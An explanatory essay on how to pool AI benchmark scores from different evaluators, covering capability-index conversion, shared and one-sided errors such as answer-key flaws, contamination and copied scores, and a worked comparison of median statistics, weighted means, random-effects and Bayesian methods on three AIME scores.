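WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Epoch AI's figures imply that a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula converts both scores to a capability of about 150, despite the 13-point gap between them.

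*A benchmark is a sensor* uses the same relationship to estimate a model's ECI from a single benchmark, along with the precision of the estimate. The precision varies by benchmark, since a score 5 points below the expected one lowers the estimate by about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but only 1.1 on ARC-AGI. Median statistics doesn't require equal precision, so an analyst could convert results on seven benchmarks to ECI values, sort them and take X(2) to X(6) as the interval for the common quantity, *C*.

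### What a common scale assumes

The conversion replaces the missing common value with one whose existence depends on a model. The model's main assumption is that a single number describes an AI system's capability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but defend it as the simplest starting point.

Some evidence suggests that the number is useful anyway and that benchmarks have something in common. In their data, which contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the fitted formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Capability also correlated strongly with the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete, a measure not used in the fit. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) fitted similar curves to scores reported by developers and tried to predict how models would rank on benchmarks left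 out of the fit. In its stricter comparison, using all the eligible benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839.

The benchmarks don't have everything in common, and results differ from the formula's predictions in a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. So for a Claude model, a coding result would usually convert to a capability above *C*, and an image result to one below it. The converted results would have different medians, and the interval would again cover the middle of a fixed list, this time a list of benchmarks. Adding coding tests would raise a Claude model's pooled value.

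The pattern is more extreme when humans are included on the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most humans score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can reproduce both orderings, so the paper uses four separate skills.

A second assumption is that the difficulties and slopes are correct, but they are estimates based partly on the same scores that the analyst wants to convert. An error in one benchmark's difficulty shifts the converted value of every model tested on it. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. If so, results on those benchmarks would tend to convert to capability values that are too high. The fit estimates all the difficulties together, so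 the errors in them are not independent.

Scores near 0 or 100% are also a problem because the formula uses log-odds. Epoch AI limits scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting, but even with that limit, a perfect score on WeirdML would convert to an ECI of about 232, roughly 80 points above GPT-5. The median can tolerate one such outlier. But if answer-key errors keep every model below, say, 95%, a very capable model's score will convert to an ECI that is too low, and rank-based methods can't correct that.

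*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing of the ECI scale comes from modelling assumptions, as with IQ. Stretching the finished scale would not harm median statistics, since the interval would stretch with it. But choosing a different curve for the conversion could change the order of the results, because each benchmark's scores go through the curve separately. Lin and Lin use a normal curve and Epoch AI uses a logistic one, and neither is obviously right.

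The conversion doesn't remove differences in setup either. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but Ho and colleagues say that the external sources generally used different scaffolds for different models. The choice of benchmarks is also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit. In Lin and Lin's tests, adding copies of a benchmark already in the pool moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when every entry counted equally, and by 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. A median-statistics interval would treat each copy as an independent result.

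The meaning of "general capability" depends on which benchmarks are on the list. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build an index for that field. An analyst could pool seven converted results from the general list, get a narrow interval, and learn almost nothing about whether the model can break into a computer network.

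## What if evaluators share errors or err in the same direction?

The binomial calculation treats each result as a separate coin toss, so it is valid only if evaluators' errors are independent. That is unlikely for AI benchmarks, because evaluators download the same questions and answer key, many run the same harness, and some copy scores from one another. A shared error can shift several results together, leaving them in close agreement on the wrong number.

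### What evaluators have in common

Most evaluators grade answers with a benchmark's published answer key, so an error in the key affects nearly every result. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. One of these, CMT-Benchmark, has 50 problems about condensed matter. The physicists corrected 29 of the problems or their reference answers and dropped one problem. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Claude Fable 5 gained 32 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28. Evaluators using the original problems and answers could have agreed closely on scores that were all about 30 points too low.

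GPT-5.6-Sol's rise from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, is harder to interpret. The physicists audited only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and they dropped flawed questions instead of repairing them. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116. If the model had failed all 86 missing questions, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82%.

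Cybersecurity benchmarks have errors in their answer keys too. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions as suspicious because the answer key disagreed with the models' majority answer. An automated checker examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 wrong labels. The error rate across the full benchmarks is probably much lower, because these questions were selected for being suspicious.

Evaluators also share grading code. PHYBench's official grader gave GPT-5.6-Sol no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity in the form √6P/18. RedSage-Bench's official stopping rule, which wiped out Qwen3.6's score, is a similar fault. Evaluators who use the same hosting company to access an open model also share that company's faults.

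Some tests need a second language model, such as the one that plays the customer in Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four models with three simulated customers in three kinds of business for *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's report on training an open model. Changing the customer moved scores by up to 23.7 points, and scores were highest with Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer in all twelve combinations of model and business. Evaluators who all used Sonnet 5 might agree well with each other, but their scores would be higher than those of evaluators who used an older model as the customer.

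If a model's training data included a test's answers, every evaluator who uses that test may get an inflated score, however carefully they work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models it probed could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

Evaluators also check their work against each other's scores. According to Epoch AI, people who test models through outside hosts have to experiment a lot, trying to reproduce known scores. This is a sensible way to find faults, but if an evaluator stops debugging once its score matches the developer's, the two results are not independent.

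### Copied scores

A copied score adds no information, but an analyst who doesn't recognise it will count it as another independent result. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open models, sampled at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports. Only eight reports included reruns of the rival models under one setup, and eight included any third-party evaluation.

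Language models classified the reports for this study. A program confirmed that the passages the models quoted exist, but no human has checked the classifications. The two main models agreed fairly well on which reports had copied scores.

Chang and colleagues' report copies 14 scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, three from OpenAI's own report, nine from other developers' reports and two from leaderboards. Five of the nine come from Alibaba's report on Qwen3.5, so an analyst who collected both documents would count those five twice. Chang and colleagues state the source of every copied score, which makes the duplicates easy to remove. The choice of source also matters. On Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, gpt-oss-120B scores 58.3% in a report by NVIDIA and 45.3% on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. If several reports copied the same one of these scores, that score could become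 the median.

Suppose seven evaluators measure a model independently, three websites copy one of the scores, and an analyst counts ten results. The interval from X(2) to X(9) has a stated coverage of 97.9%, but its true coverage is 89.1% because four of the ten results are the same score and always fall on the same side of the true value. The coverage of the narrower interval from X(3) to X(8) drops further, from 89.1% to 65.6%.

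Astronomers have faced this problem too. Gott and colleagues checked their result against 46 values that Huchra had added to his catalogue of Hubble constants after their first analysis. They left out one of the new values because it was their own median of 67, taken from a preprint.

### When shared tasks cause an error

Whether sharing a set of tasks causes an error depends on what the evaluators want to measure. Someone checking a leaderboard entry wants the system's score on those tasks under the official answer key. The tasks and key define that score, even if they contain mistakes, so sharing them causes no error.

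Mistakes in the answer key are shared errors whether the target is the share of these tasks that the model really solves or its general ability, meaning its accuracy on all tasks of this kind. The choice of tasks is a shared error only when the target is general ability.

This error can easily be larger than the differences between evaluators. For a score of about 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and much of that can come from the choice of questions. In Epoch AI's comparison with published scores, six of the eight gaps were under 2 points. The results would look precise because they agree, even though most of the uncertainty about general ability would affect them all equally.

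### How much coverage a shared error costs

Let *T* be the target quantity. Suppose evaluator *i* reports

*X*ᵢ = *T* + *S* + *e*ᵢ,

where *S* is the shared error and *e*ᵢ is that evaluator's own error. Assume that all the errors are independent of each other and follow the same normal distribution, centred on zero. The shared error is then typically as large as each evaluator's own.

Now measure everything from the point *T* + *S*, around which the results scatter. Seen from there, evaluator *i*'s result lies at *e*ᵢ and the target lies at −*S*. A normal distribution centred on zero is symmetric, so −*S* has the same distribution as each *e*ᵢ. The target and the *n* results are therefore *n* + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and the target is equally likely to take any rank among them. It falls outside the range of the results only if it ranks lowest or highest, which has probability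 2/(*n* + 1), so

coverage of the full range = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

With six results, the coverage is 71.4% (5/7) instead of 96.9%. Reaching 95% takes 39 results. This coverage formula is the same as Gott and colleagues' formula for where the next evaluator's score will fall, because with a shared error of this size, the interval is as likely to contain the target as it is to contain one more result.

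By the same argument, the interval from X(*k*) to X(*n*+1−*k*) covers the target with probability 1 − 2*k*/(*n* + 1). For twenty results, the interval from X(6) to X(15) has a stated coverage of 95.9% but a true coverage of 9/21, or 42.9%. Even the full range of twenty results covers the target only 90.5% of the time.

The ranks are equally likely only when the two kinds of error have the same spread. Numerical integration gives the coverage for other ratios:

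| Typical size of the shared error | Coverage of the range of six results | Results needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 6 |
| Half of each evaluator's own error | 89% | 9 |
| Equal to it | 71% | 39 |
| Twice as large | 45% | More than 10,000 |

Small shared errors are therefore tolerable with a few more results, but large ones are not. A large shared error puts the target far from all the results, and when errors are normally distributed, the range widens too slowly to reach it as results are added.

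These figures are averages over the possible values of the shared error, but in any given pool that error has only one value. The range of six results has its full 96.9% coverage if that value is zero, but 13% if it is two standard deviations of an evaluator's own error. The spread of the results looks the same in both cases.

### When most errors fall on one side

Once a shared error has taken a particular value, it pushes most results to one side of the target. Separate errors can do the same if they all tend in one direction. In both cases, each result no longer has an even chance of falling above or below the target.

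Suppose each result independently has an 80% chance of falling below the target. The range of six results misses the target if all six fall below it, which has probability 0.8⁶, or 26.2%, or if all six fall above it, which is very unlikely. The range therefore covers the target 73.8% of the time. With twenty results, the standard 95% interval for the median runs from the sixth-lowest result to the sixth-highest, and it covers the target about 20% of the time.

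| Number of results | Interval | Stated coverage | If 60% of results tend to be too low | If 80% tend to be too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | X(1) to X(6) | 96.9% | 94.9% | 73.8% |
| 9 | X(2) to X(8) | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.4% |
| 12 | X(3) to X(10) | 96.1% | 91.4% | 44.2% |
| 20 | X(6) to X(15) | 95.9% | 87.3% | 19.6% |
| 50 | X(18) to X(33) | 96.7% | 76.3% | 0.6% |

More results make the coverage worse because the interval narrows around the median of the evaluators' scores, while the target stays at their 80th percentile. With six results, one score above the target is enough for the interval to include it. With twenty, six scores have to be above the target, but on average only four are. With fifty, eighteen have to be above it, but on average only ten are.

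A slight imbalance between results that are too low and too high does little harm in a small pool but is serious in a large one. If 60% of results tend to be too low, the range of six results still covers the target 94.9% of the time. Shared errors are therefore a bigger concern than a slight imbalance for an analyst with few results.

An analyst who knew that 80% of results fall below the target could build an interval for the 80th percentile instead of the median. The full range of 14 results would give at least 95% coverage. But the analyst doesn't know that percentage and can't work it out from the scores, because their order doesn't show where the target lies.

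### What pushes scores down, and what pushes them up

Many evaluation faults can only lower a score, as when a host cuts replies short. Anthropic describes a similar effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the test environment enforces a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

The interface through which an evaluator calls the model also affects scores. OpenAI, as cited by Epoch AI, reports up to 3% better scores on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface than with the standard one. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. An evaluator who wants to test many models with one piece of software will tend to choose the standard interface and score some models too low.

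Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. When it is done poorly, with weak prompts or tools, the model also scores below its ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave its models large token budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but only one simple scaffold. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve.

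Other errors raise scores. An agent with web access may find the test's answers online. An evaluator who adjusts the scaffold for each model may overfit it to the benchmark. Developers could take a majority vote over many answers and report the result as an ordinary score, though Epoch AI found no evidence of this on GPQA-Diamond.

The effect of selective reporting on coverage is easy to calculate. Suppose a single run is equally likely to score above or below the target, but each evaluator makes two runs and publishes the higher score. A published score then falls below the target only a quarter of the time, and the range of six published scores covers the target 82.2% of the time. If each evaluator publishes the best of three runs, coverage falls to 55.1%. With twenty evaluators who each publish the best of three, the usual interval covers the target about 3% of the time.

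SWE-bench Verified has shared errors in both directions. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a specific function name that the task description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning recalled release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. The flaws could lower an uncontaminated model's score by as much as 16 points, while solving those 31 tasks adds about 6. The net error depends on what each model has memorized, and it is the same for everyone who evaluates a given model.

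Upward and downward errors can't be assumed to cancel. Gott and colleagues considered four possible errors in the distances used in most estimates of the Hubble constant. Two would have raised the constant and two would have lowered it. They thought it would be unlucky if all four pointed the same way, but said that assuming they cancelled was "not justified" because their sizes differed. For AI benchmarks, the balance probably also shifts with time. A new private test has had little chance to leak, and evaluators have had little practice with it, so the main worry is that scores are too low. An old public test is more likely to have leaked, which can raise scores.

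### The highest result or the middle one

Suppose evaluators are testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If weak elicitation causes most of the disagreement, five low scores are poor evidence against one high score, because the five evaluators may have failed to find what the sixth found. In the extreme case where every error lowers the score, the highest score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and the whole median-statistics interval lies below that ability.

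*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for looking at the upper end of the results. Abilities that appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so finding them early gives institutions time to prepare. The paper also notes that evaluators need a large sample only to measure average performance. An evaluator who studies a few tasks can step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA.

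The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The median result from a mixed group of evaluators can't meet that standard unless most of them do.

There is still a reason to use the median, because the highest score rises with the number of evaluators even if the model and the methods stay the same. If errors are normally distributed, the highest of six results is on average 1.27 standard deviations too high, and the highest of twenty is 1.87. If the standard deviation from run to run is 3 points, that is a bias of about 4 points for six evaluators and 6 for twenty.

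The highest score is the most likely to be inflated by an error. Berriche and colleagues' audit includes scores of 0.2%, 70.9% and 100% for Gemma-4 on CTI-Bench. Choosing the 100% score would be absurd because it rested on only two answers. The median, 70.9%, came from the standardised setup.

The European code also calls for elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A score that takes a large expert team and a huge computing budget to achieve may be poor evidence of what a small criminal group could do today. The median is also the more natural summary for a buyer who wants to know how a model usually performs.

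For dangerous abilities, it is best to start from the highest result and test whether it holds up. The evaluator should check the transcripts for leaked answers and grading errors, then rerun the setup that produced the result and report the new score, which removes the bias from picking the luckiest run. This requires access to the setup and a few new runs, but not six evaluators. The median can then show how much of that performance ordinary testing brings out.

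### Removing copies, grouping and simulating

Removing copies is the remedy for dependence that loses the fewest results, but it can still leave too few. If three of eight results are copies, only five remain, and their full range has 93.75% coverage. Identical scores may indicate copying, but two evaluators can get the same score by chance on a short test, so the analyst has to trace where each number came from.

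A second remedy is to group results by shared setup and use the median of each group, as Gott and colleagues did when they reduced 331 estimates of the Hubble constant to 18 types. Suppose there are 18 results, three from each of six harnesses, and each harness adds an error as large as an evaluator's own. If the analyst ignores the grouping, the interval from X(5) to X(14) has a stated coverage of 96.9% but a true coverage of 90.0%. The interval from the lowest to the highest of the six group medians has a true coverage of 96.9% if the harness errors are independent and equally likely to push results above or below the target.

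The drawback is that only the number of groups counts, however many evaluators each one contains. A 95% interval needs at least six groups, or nine if it leaves out the highest and lowest group medians. A hundred evaluators who used only the three MMLU programs that Hugging Face compared would form just three groups, and the range of the three medians would have at most 75% coverage.

Choosing the groups is also difficult. Two evaluators may share a harness while one of them shares a host with a third. Putting all three in one group is safe, but a few more such links can merge the whole pool into a single group. The analyst often can't see the links. On MMLU-Pro, Reuel and colleagues found that 4,975 of 5,079 results (98%) lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun.

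Grouping doesn't correct an error that all the groups share, as in the case of Pluto's mass. If every harness uses the same wrong answer key, every group median is wrong. The error can be fixed by correcting the key and regrading the answers, as Ansari and colleagues did for some of their benchmarks. This requires experts and either the model's saved answers or a new run of the model, but no extra evaluators.

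A third remedy is to keep all the results and simulate their dependence. Leaf and Melia (2017) did this in *Analyzing H(z) Data using Two-point Diagnostics* for measurements of how fast the universe expanded at different times. Earlier researchers had compared such measurements in pairs and applied median statistics to the pairs. Thirty measurements give 435 pairs, but each measurement appears in 29 of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

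Leaf and Melia simulated a million sets of 30 measurements, formed the 435 pairs in each set, and recorded how far the median deviated. The binomial calculation puts the limits of a 68% interval about ten places either side of the middle pair, but the simulation put them 26 places away, at the 192nd and 244th values. When they applied the wider limits to one of the earlier comparisons, a conflict with the standard cosmological model shrank from 2.8 standard errors to 0.96. Another fell from 4.4 to 1.5.

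The simulation worked because Leaf and Melia knew exactly which pairs shared a measurement. They also had to assume that the errors were normal and of the stated size to generate the artificial data, the two assumptions that median statistics was meant to avoid. But they concluded that the published errors were probably too large, since between 85% and 97% of pairs agreed within one standard error, rather than the expected 68%.

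An analyst of AI evaluations would have to assume even more, because the simulation requires the size of the shared error relative to evaluators' own errors. Depending on that ratio, 95% coverage can take nine results, 39 or more than 10,000. The analyst can't tell from the scores which case applies, because an error common to all of them shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

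## How does it compare with other ways of pooling the same scores?

Median statistics uses only the order of the results. Other pooling methods also use the distances between scores, the stated errors or the recorded setups, which requires further assumptions.

### Three scores for Qwen3.5

Chang and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, has published scores of 92.92, 90.36 and 89.48 on AIME 25, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition. The test has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one question. The three organisations that produced the scores used the same questions, so every interval below is for accuracy on those 30, and any error the scores share would affect all the methods alike.

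The highest score comes from Red Hat's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-NVFP4*, the documentation for a compressed version of the model. Red Hat tested the original for comparison. The published settings are the lighteval harness, a temperature of 1.0 and replies of up to 64,000 tokens.

The middle score comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a competing model. For other developers' models, NVIDIA used official scores where they existed. Otherwise it took scores from public sites that collect them or ran the test itself. It doesn't say which it did for this score. Chang and colleagues prefer developers' own figures but took this one from NVIDIA, so Alibaba's documentation probably has no AIME 25 score.

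The lowest score is attributed to the *Mach-Mind-4-Flash Technical Report* (2026) from the carmaker Li Auto, which presents a 35-billion-parameter model as matching models with around 100 billion parameters.

The decimals hint at the number of runs. One run of 30 questions can score 90.00 or 93.33 but nothing between, so each published figure must be an average. If the evaluators averaged complete runs, 92.92 needs at least eight runs (223 correct answers out of 240). Red Hat reports eight runs of AIME 2025 for a smaller Qwen3.5 model, which supports a count of eight. Li Auto's 89.48 needs at least 32 runs. NVIDIA's 90.36 fits 64 runs, but it also fits some other counts from 28 upward.

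These guesses put a ceiling on the chance error in each score. If an evaluator averages *r* runs and gets a share *s* correct, the run-to-run standard error is at most about

√( *s*(1 − *s*) / (30*r*) ),

and it reaches that value only if every question is equally hard for the model.

| Evaluator | Score | Runs assumed | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 92.92 | 8 | 1.7 |
| NVIDIA | 90.36 | 64 | 0.7 |
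| Li Auto | 89.48 | 32 | 1.0 |

### The median and the ordinary mean

The median of the three scores is 90.36. Their full range, 89.48 to 92.92, is a 75% interval, the highest level possible with median statistics and three results.

The most familiar alternative is the mean with a *t* interval,

*x̄* ± *t* · *s* / √*n*,

where *s* is now the standard deviation of the results and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of results falls. The mean is 90.92 and the standard deviation is 1.79. For 95% confidence with three results, *t* is 4.30, so the interval runs from 86.5 to 95.4.

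At the same confidence level, the *t* interval and the range are almost equally wide here. A 75% *t* interval runs from 89.3 to 92.6, a width of 3.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the range. A 95% *t* interval has to extend beyond the observed scores, and the assumption of normal errors determines how far.

Three scores are too few to test the *t* interval's assumption of normality, which can be badly wrong. Suppose one evaluator in ten has a fault that lowers its score by 20 points, while the others all score within a tenth of a point of each other. The mean over all evaluators is about 2 points below the fault-free score. But 73% of the time, none of the three evaluators has the fault, and their scores agree so closely that the *t* interval is too narrow to reach the mean. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the mean at most 27% of the time. The range of the three scores still covers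 the median the stated 75% of the time.

With more results, a stray score can widen the *t* interval without changing the median-statistics interval. For the seven invented scores used earlier, the 95% *t* interval is 62.6 to 73.1. If the highest score were 95 instead of 79, the *t* interval would be 59.7 to 80.6, about twice as wide, while the 87.5% median-statistics interval would stay at 64 to 70.

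### Weighting by the stated errors

Neither method so far uses the stated errors. The inverse-variance weighted mean does, giving result *i* with standard error σᵢ the weight *w*ᵢ = 1/σᵢ²:

*x̄*ᵥ = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σ *w*ᵢ).

A result with half the error of another gets four times the weight. If all the results measure the same quantity and their errors are independent and correctly stated, no other unbiased weighting is more precise.

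With the largest standard errors from the table, NVIDIA's score gets 61% of the weight, Li Auto's 28% and Red Hat's 10%. The weighted mean is 90.4, with a 95% interval of 89.3 to 91.4. That interval is less than a quarter as wide as the *t* interval and excludes Red Hat's score. The true standard errors would make it even narrower, because some questions are surely harder for the model than others.

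The weighted mean's narrow uncertainty range is justified only if the scores disagree solely because of chance in the answers. NVIDIA's score has the most weight because it appears to average the most runs, so the weighted mean favours the evaluator with the most computing power, even if another has a better setup.

### Testing whether the scores disagree

The claim that chance explains everything can be tested with Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances from the weighted mean, each measured against its stated error:

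*Q* = Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵥ)².

If the results share a true value and have correctly stated normal errors, *Q* follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of *n* − 1. A much larger value means the results are discordant. The three AIME scores give a *Q* of 3.2. Chance alone would give 2 on average, and would give 3.2 or more about 20% of the time.

This result may understate the conflict between the scores, because the standard errors are upper limits. Suppose the model always solves 24 of the 30 questions and solves each of the other six half the time. Its average is still 90%, but the standard errors are only about three quarters of the limits. *Q* rises to 5.7, and the *p*-value falls to 0.06. With slightly smaller errors, the scores would count as discordant at the usual 5% level. Deciding whether these three organisations disagree therefore requires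 per-question results, which the scores don't include.

Median statistics cannot help with this question. If each of the three evaluators had stated a standard error of 5 points, roughly what a single run would give, *Q* would be 0.26 and the scores would agree better than expected. If each had stated an error of 0.5 points, *Q* would be 25.5, and a value that high would occur by chance about three times in a million. The 75% median-statistics interval is 89.48 to 92.92 in both cases, because the calculation does not use the stated errors.

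Median statistics ignore the stated errors, so mistakes in those errors don't distort the interval. But this also means the method can't show whether the scores differ by more than their stated errors would explain. A wide interval may just mean that each evaluator made few runs. An analyst who wants to know whether the scores really disagree has to calculate *Q* or a similar statistic first.

*Q* can miss real disagreement for two reasons. First, error bars that include uncertainty from the choice of questions are too large for this comparison, as they were in Epoch AI's check of developers' scores, and they make *Q* too small. Second, *Q* has low power in small pools. If differences in setup add a spread as large as each evaluator's own error, *Q* crosses the 5% threshold only 22% of the time with three results and 35% with six.

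The *Q* test is decisive when the errors are clearly stated and the gap is large. The British and American institutes' scores for Llama-3.1 405B on the reading benchmark SQuAD2.0 were 73.3 ± 0.4 and 82.7 ± 0.3. If the ± values are treated as standard errors, *Q* is 353, compared with about 1 expected by chance.

### Widening the errors by the Birge ratio

An analyst who finds a large *Q* can keep the weighted mean and enlarge its error. The Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, compares *Q* with its expected value:

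*R* = √( *Q* / (*n* − 1) ).

If *R* is greater than 1, the analyst multiplies the standard error of the weighted mean by *R*. For the AIME scores, *R* is 1.26, which widens the 95% interval from 89.3–91.4 to 89.1–91.7. This interval treats *R* as exact, but with only three results *R* is a rough estimate. To account for this, the analyst can replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the *t* value of 4.30, which widens the interval to 87.5–93.2.

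The Birge ratio correction assumes that every evaluator understated its error by the same factor, so that the relative weights are right and only the overall scale needs fixing. Few causes of disagreement among AI evaluators work that way. For example, if one evaluator's software cuts off long replies, its score is wrong and the others' error bars are fine. The correction still widens all the error bars equally, so the faulty score keeps its full weight.

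The weighted mean of the two SQuAD2.0 scores is 79.3, with a standard error of 0.24. Multiplying that error by the Birge ratio of 18.8 widens it to 4.5. The wider error rightly reflects the conflict between the scores, but neither institute's prompts produced a score near 79.

### Estimating the spread between evaluators

The random-effects model gives each evaluator its own true score. Evaluator *i* reports

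*x*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where μ is the mean over all possible evaluators, *u*ᵢ is the effect of this evaluator's setup and *e*ᵢ is chance. The model assumes that both *u*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are normal, with variances τ² and σᵢ². Once the analyst has an estimate of τ², the weights become 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). A large τ² makes them nearly equal, so an evaluator can't dominate the average just by making more runs.

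A common estimate of τ² uses the excess of *Q* over its expected value:

τ² = ( *Q* − (*n* − 1) ) / ( Σ *w*ᵢ − Σ *w*ᵢ² / Σ *w*ᵢ ),

or zero if that is negative. For the AIME scores, τ comes out at 0.8 points. The pooled estimate is 90.5, with a 95% interval of 89.0 to 91.9.

This model fits the problem better than the Birge ratio because it treats setup differences as a separate source of variation. But three results provide very little information about τ. The usual 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 11 points, so the evaluators' setups could be almost identical or very different. Even if the true spread between evaluators equals each evaluator's own error, the estimate of τ is zero 39% of the time with three results and 22% with six. The model then reduces to the weighted mean and gives the same narrow interval.

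The usual interval treats the estimate of τ as the true value. With three equally precise results, its coverage is 96% when the evaluators don't differ and 91% when the spread between them equals the error in each result. As the spread grows, coverage falls towards 81%, or towards 89% with six results. A standard correction, the Hartung–Knapp method, rescales the error and uses the *t* multiplier. For the AIME scores it gives an interval of 87.0 to 93.9, which accounts for the uncertainty but is twice as wide as the range of the scores.

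The model is much more informative with more data. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) applied it to 195 accuracies from 20 studies of software that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts. The paper used three levels instead of two because results from the same study are not independent. The average accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval of 75% to 85%, and *Q* was 518,042, where chance would give 194. About 71% of the variation beyond chance was between studies and 29% was within them.

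The variances in that analysis imply that a new result from a new study would fall anywhere from about 49% to 98%. The narrow interval describes an average over very different datasets and algorithms, so it would be little help to someone choosing a classifier. The mean over evaluators, μ, has the same limitation as the median.

### Allowing for wrong results

A Bayesian analyst can build the possibility of a bad result into the calculation. In the simplest version, each result is sound with probability *p*. A sound result scatters around the true value μ by its stated error, and a bad one scatters much more widely, by an extra amount *S*. The probability of the scores, for given values of μ and *p*, is then the product over all results of

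*p* · N(*x*ᵢ; μ, σᵢ²) + (1 − *p*) · N(*x*ᵢ; μ, σᵢ² + *S*²),

where N(*x*; μ, *v*) is the normal density at *x* with mean μ and variance *v*. The analyst combines this with prior beliefs about μ and *p*. A result far from the others probably belongs to the wide component, so it loses most of its influence without anyone having to delete it.

The physicist William Press used a method of this kind on the Hubble constant in 1997. He began with 13 reputable measurements and gave less weight to those that were unlikely to be right given the rest. Gott and colleagues applied median statistics to the same 13:

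| Method | Estimate | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press's Bayesian analysis | 74 | 66–82 | 95% |
| Median statistics | 73 | 55–81 | 97.8% |

The centres and upper limits of the two results agree closely, and Gott and colleagues call the results nearly identical, stressing that theirs did not use the 13 error estimates. However, the lower limits are 11 units apart, and the median-statistics interval is 26 units wide compared with 16 for Press's. Its higher confidence level explains little of the extra width, since stretching Press's range to 97.8% on a normal curve gives only about 65 to 83. The stated errors were evidently useful in this case. Both ranges contain all the current estimates given earlier, from 67.24 to 73.50, so later measurements don't favour one method over the other.

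Bethapudi and Desai expect Bayesian estimates to be more accurate than medians in most cases, but note that the Bayesian estimates need a prior and more computation. The prior is a bigger problem than the computation, which is trivial for a handful of benchmark scores.

Suppose that bad AIME results scatter by an extra 10 points and that, before seeing the scores, the analyst considers any share of bad results equally likely. The pooled estimate is then 90.4, with a 95% interval of 88.9 to 92.8. The probability that a score is bad falls from 50% to 22% for Red Hat, 11% for NVIDIA and 13% for Li Auto. If the analyst instead assumes from the start that one result in ten is bad, the interval shrinks to 89.3–91.4, practically the same as for the plain weighted mean. Three scores are too few to show which assumption is better. A record of how often past evaluations turned out to be faulty could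 show that if it covered similar benchmarks and evaluators.

The model also assumes that all sound results measure the same true value. It can discount one faulty harness among six, but if three evaluators use one good setup and three use another, it will treat one group as mistaken or place μ somewhere between them.

For the three AIME scores, the choice of method changes the estimate very little but has a large effect on the interval:

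| Method | Estimate | Interval | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median statistics | 90.4 | 89.5–92.9 | 75% |
| Mean with *t* interval | 90.9 | 86.5–95.4 | 95% |
| Weighted mean | 90.4 | 89.3–91.4 | 95% |
| Weighted mean with Birge ratio | 90.4 | 89.1–91.7 | 95% |
| The same, with *t* multiplier | 90.4 | 87.5–93.2 | 95% |
| Random effects | 90.5 | 89.0–91.9 | 95% |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 90.5 | 87.0–93.9 | 95% |
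| Bayesian, unknown share of bad results | 90.4 | 88.9–92.8 | 95% |

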